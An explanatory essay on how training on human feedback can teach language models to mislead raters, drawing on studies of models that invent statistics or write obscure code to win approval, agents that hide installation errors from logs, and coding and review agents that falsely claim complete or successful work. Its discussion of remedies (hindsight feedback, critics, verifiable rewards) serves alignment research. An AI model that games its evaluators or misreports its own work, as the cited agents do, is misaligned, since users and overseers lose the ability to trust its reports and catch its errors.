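Let $c$ be the share of reports that are correct, $t$ the share of correct reports that managers approve, and $f$ the share of incorrect reports that they approve. Overall approval is

$$c\,t+(1-c)\,f$$

If 60% of reports are correct ($c=0.6$), and managers approve 90% of the correct ones ($t=0.9$) and 30% of the incorrect ones ($f=0.3$), they approve 66% of all reports. Training could raise this figure by making more reports correct or by making the incorrect ones more convincing. If $f$ rises to 0.7 and nothing else changes, approval rises to 82%, and so do the scores from an accurate reward model, although 40% of reports are still incorrect.

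The incentive to do the work properly also shrinks. At first, replacing an incorrect report with a correct one raises the chance of approval from 0.3 to 0.9. Once $f$ is 0.7, the same improvement raises it only from 0.7 to 0.9.

### More approval without more correct answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all the problem's unit tests (34 on average).

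The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For each task, people then judged the models' outputs on 250 questions, from both before and after training. For question answering, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

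The question-answering runs used one of two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's judgments, almost as high as the correlation between two people's judgments (0.63).

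| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. With two possible answers, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

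Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, but the trained models' mistakes were harder to catch. In question answering, the models backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotation, and contradicted themselves less often. In programming, the code became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, and incorrect programs could pass all of them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer layout made the error easy to find.

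For comparison, the researchers also trained models by rewarding only correct answers and programs that passed every test. People judged the outputs on 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong outputs that people approved grew much less than before. This suggests that the misleading outputs came from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

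The models were small by current standards, and few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes. A reward based on two easy tests is also cruder than most developers would use. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled evaluators would have been harder to mislead.

### A dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, based on the experiment's code. In the question-answering task, the reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage, so they could not determine which answer was right and could only reward arguments that sounded right. The policy did receive the passage, but it was cut so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The policy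 could therefore learn little except to guess and argue well.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original policy's accuracy had stayed at about 50%. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the shortened text doesn't fully explain the original result.

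Wen and colleagues replied that they had built in the flaws on purpose, because limited information is part of realistic human evaluation. That defence is reasonable for the reward model, since a rater with three minutes hasn't read the whole passage either. It is weaker for the policy, because developers would normally give it the material it needs. The paper didn't mention either restriction.

The critics did not repeat the human study or re-run the other two versions. The programming result has therefore not been overturned, but it is in some doubt because the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

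### When the agent can hide an error

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes mathematically what RLHF teaches an agent when raters see only part of what it did. (This is a different group from the one that developed MTPO.) In the paper's main example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then a program called CUDA, and the rater reads only the log. The agent can try to install CUDA in the ordinary way, try with a command that keeps error messages out of the log, or skip it.

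These values are invented for illustration. A working installation is worth 4, a failed attempt −3, and skipping CUDA 0. Suppressing errors subtracts 1, because it makes later faults harder to trace. Installation works half the time. When CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the rater thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent skipped it, so she values that log at $0.1\times(-4)=-0.4$. When the log shows a successful installation, she assumes that the agent suppressed nothing.

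| Agent's choice | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Try, with errors shown | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Try, with errors hidden | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Skip CUDA | 0 | −0.4 |

RLHF trains on the rater's values, so it teaches the agent to hide errors, the worst of the three choices. It would avoid this only if the rater believed that at least 75% of clean logs came from runs with a hidden failure.

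Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**. Let $J$ be a policy's true average value and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value raters would give it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which raters overestimate outcomes, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate them. In each average, all other outcomes count as zero. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both $E^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are higher than under the best policy. In the example, hiding errors raises $E^+$ from 0 to 2.3 and $J_{\text{obs}}$ from 0.5 to 1.8.

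The other failure is **overjustification**, in which the agent corrects the rater's underestimate of its work in a way that makes the overall result worse. Many installers write nothing to the log when they succeed. If the rater thinks silence means success only half the time, she values an installation worth 4 at only 2. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which proves that the installation worked but leaves her with a long, tedious log that lowers the true value by 1. She correctly values this result at 3, so RLHF teaches the agent to choose it over the plain installation worth 4. Formally, both $E^-$ and $J$ are lower than under the best policy. A sales assistant could do the same by filling the manager's page with database queries to prove that it had run them.

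The main theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log, and that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to their own estimates. If RLHF then favours a policy that isn't truly best over one that is, the favoured policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. Since

$$J_{\text{obs}}-J=E^+-E^-$$

and the favoured policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, the left side is larger for it. Either $E^+$ has risen or $E^-$ has fallen. The same holds for DPO.

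Developers could correct for this if they knew what raters assume about the things they can't see. In four small simulated cases, training with this knowledge found the best policy three times, while ordinary RLHF never did. But a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so raters' choices can't show how much they would mind the suppression.

### How accurately agents report their work

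The theory assumes that the agent affects what raters see only through its actions. In practice, an assistant usually also writes a summary of its work, which makes the problem worse because it can claim success without having achieved it.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of documents or code and to explain how they had scoped the review. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. A program checked each agent's record of actions and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared there.

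By this lenient measure, agents left files unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the unread files. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

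False reports are also common in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate collection of claims that agents withdrew after a user's challenge, 69% overstated success. One agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction for creating them. The user found out after restarting the server and getting the same errors. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

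Some misleading reports describe work that never happened. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test that puts agents under pressure, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of requests to an email service, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Other reports are accurate but leave out unfinished work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the additions a Spotify user had asked for, abandoned the removals, and reported only the additions.

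Language-model judges also often accept false claims of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps where a program can check the outcome. Agents that explicitly signal when they have finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the task was complete. Training a model on such a judge's scores would reward it for writing that message, even when it had not completed the task.

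These percentages count different things, so they can't be combined into one rate of false reporting. They also don't show how much of the problem comes from training on feedback, since none of these experiments varied the training. Yang and colleagues note that current rewards may favour correct code and announcing that the task is complete, because the accuracy of a report is harder to measure.

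### Asking for feedback after the consequences

A manager who approves a page on Monday may change her mind on Friday, after the regional heads have found the mistake. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting the judgment after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences is slow and can harm people, so they use a language model to simulate what would happen. Unlike in self-distillation on follow-up messages, the judge learns what happened after the conversation, not only what the user said next.

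In the main experiment, an assistant advised simulated customers in an online shop. Only the assistant could see a table of each product's features. Each customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, asked about the products, and decided whether to buy one. The customer then compared two such interactions. With immediate feedback, it made the comparison before learning whether the product had the feature; with hindsight feedback, it did so afterwards.

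Training on immediate feedback led the assistant to make false claims. For example, it said that two televisions had 8K resolution when none in the shop did. Satisfaction rose during this training, while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. After training on hindsight feedback, the assistant truthfully said that none of the televisions had 8K.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two assistants, each trained from Llama-3-8B. The value of the outcome was −1 if the person bought a product without the required feature and 0 if they bought nothing. If they bought a suitable product, the value was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price they paid.

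| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the first rating would have thought the two assistants equally good.

The simulated consequences needn't be perfectly accurate. The simulator doesn't take the assistant's claims into account, so the assistant gains nothing from exaggerating. But the simulation must include the fact that matters, which in the shop came from the table of features. For the sales report, the simulation would need to include the fact that the figures were gross and have someone eventually notice. An error that nobody discovers doesn't lower a rating, however late it comes. Liang and colleagues also say that longer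 chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

### Critiques that help raters

A language model can also help raters by writing a critique of the work before they judge it. The critique points out possible errors, and the rater checks them. The manager can check a claim such as "the northern total leaves out the final month" much faster than she can check a whole report.

Wen and colleagues list critiques among several ways to assist raters, citing Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024). They say that Saunders's group tested its method on subtle, misleading errors, but that most research on assisting raters hasn't done this. This is the test that matters here, because raters need the least help with obvious mistakes.

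A critic of an agent's report also needs the record of what the agent did. Yang and colleagues built such a critic, FaithDetector, which gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the preceding record and a list of typical false claims to look for, and returns verdicts with evidence for each. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The experiment compared the verdicts with the researchers' labels, so it doesn't show whether raters would judge better with FaithDetector.

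A critic cannot find a problem that depends on information missing from the record, such as the manager's unstated wish for net figures. It may also raise false alarms or miss the same kinds of errors as the model it is checking. And if developers train a critic on raters' approval, they reward it for sounding right, as they would any other policy.

Examining a model's internal activity cannot yet replace reading its work. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that takes this activity as input. It did little better than guessing on the models in their experiment, though it worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs.

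### What automatic checks leave out

A verifiable reward avoids rater mistakes because it doesn't use a rater. Wen and colleagues' comparison is evidence that this helps when the check covers everything that matters. In question answering, though, the correctness reward depended only on the chosen answer, not on the argument for it. The models' explanations remained unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure, which makes even a correct answer less useful to them.

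A check on the result also gives no reward for admitting failure. If the northern total is wrong, the assistant scores zero whether it writes "complete" or "I could not confirm the northern figures". *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studied small models and describes their disclosure of failure as "unstable under reinforcement learning". A training variant called failure-conditional anchoring did not detectably change the average rate of false claims of success.

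Developers could score an assistant's report of whether it succeeded, as well as the result itself. The assistant might earn 1 for a claim of success that a check confirms, 0 for a false claim, and 0.3 for saying that it is unsure. It would then do best to claim success only when its chance of being right is above 30%. Raising the middle score to 0.8 would make its claims more reliable. But an assistant that succeeds at 70% of tasks, and can't tell which ones, would then say it was unsure about every task.
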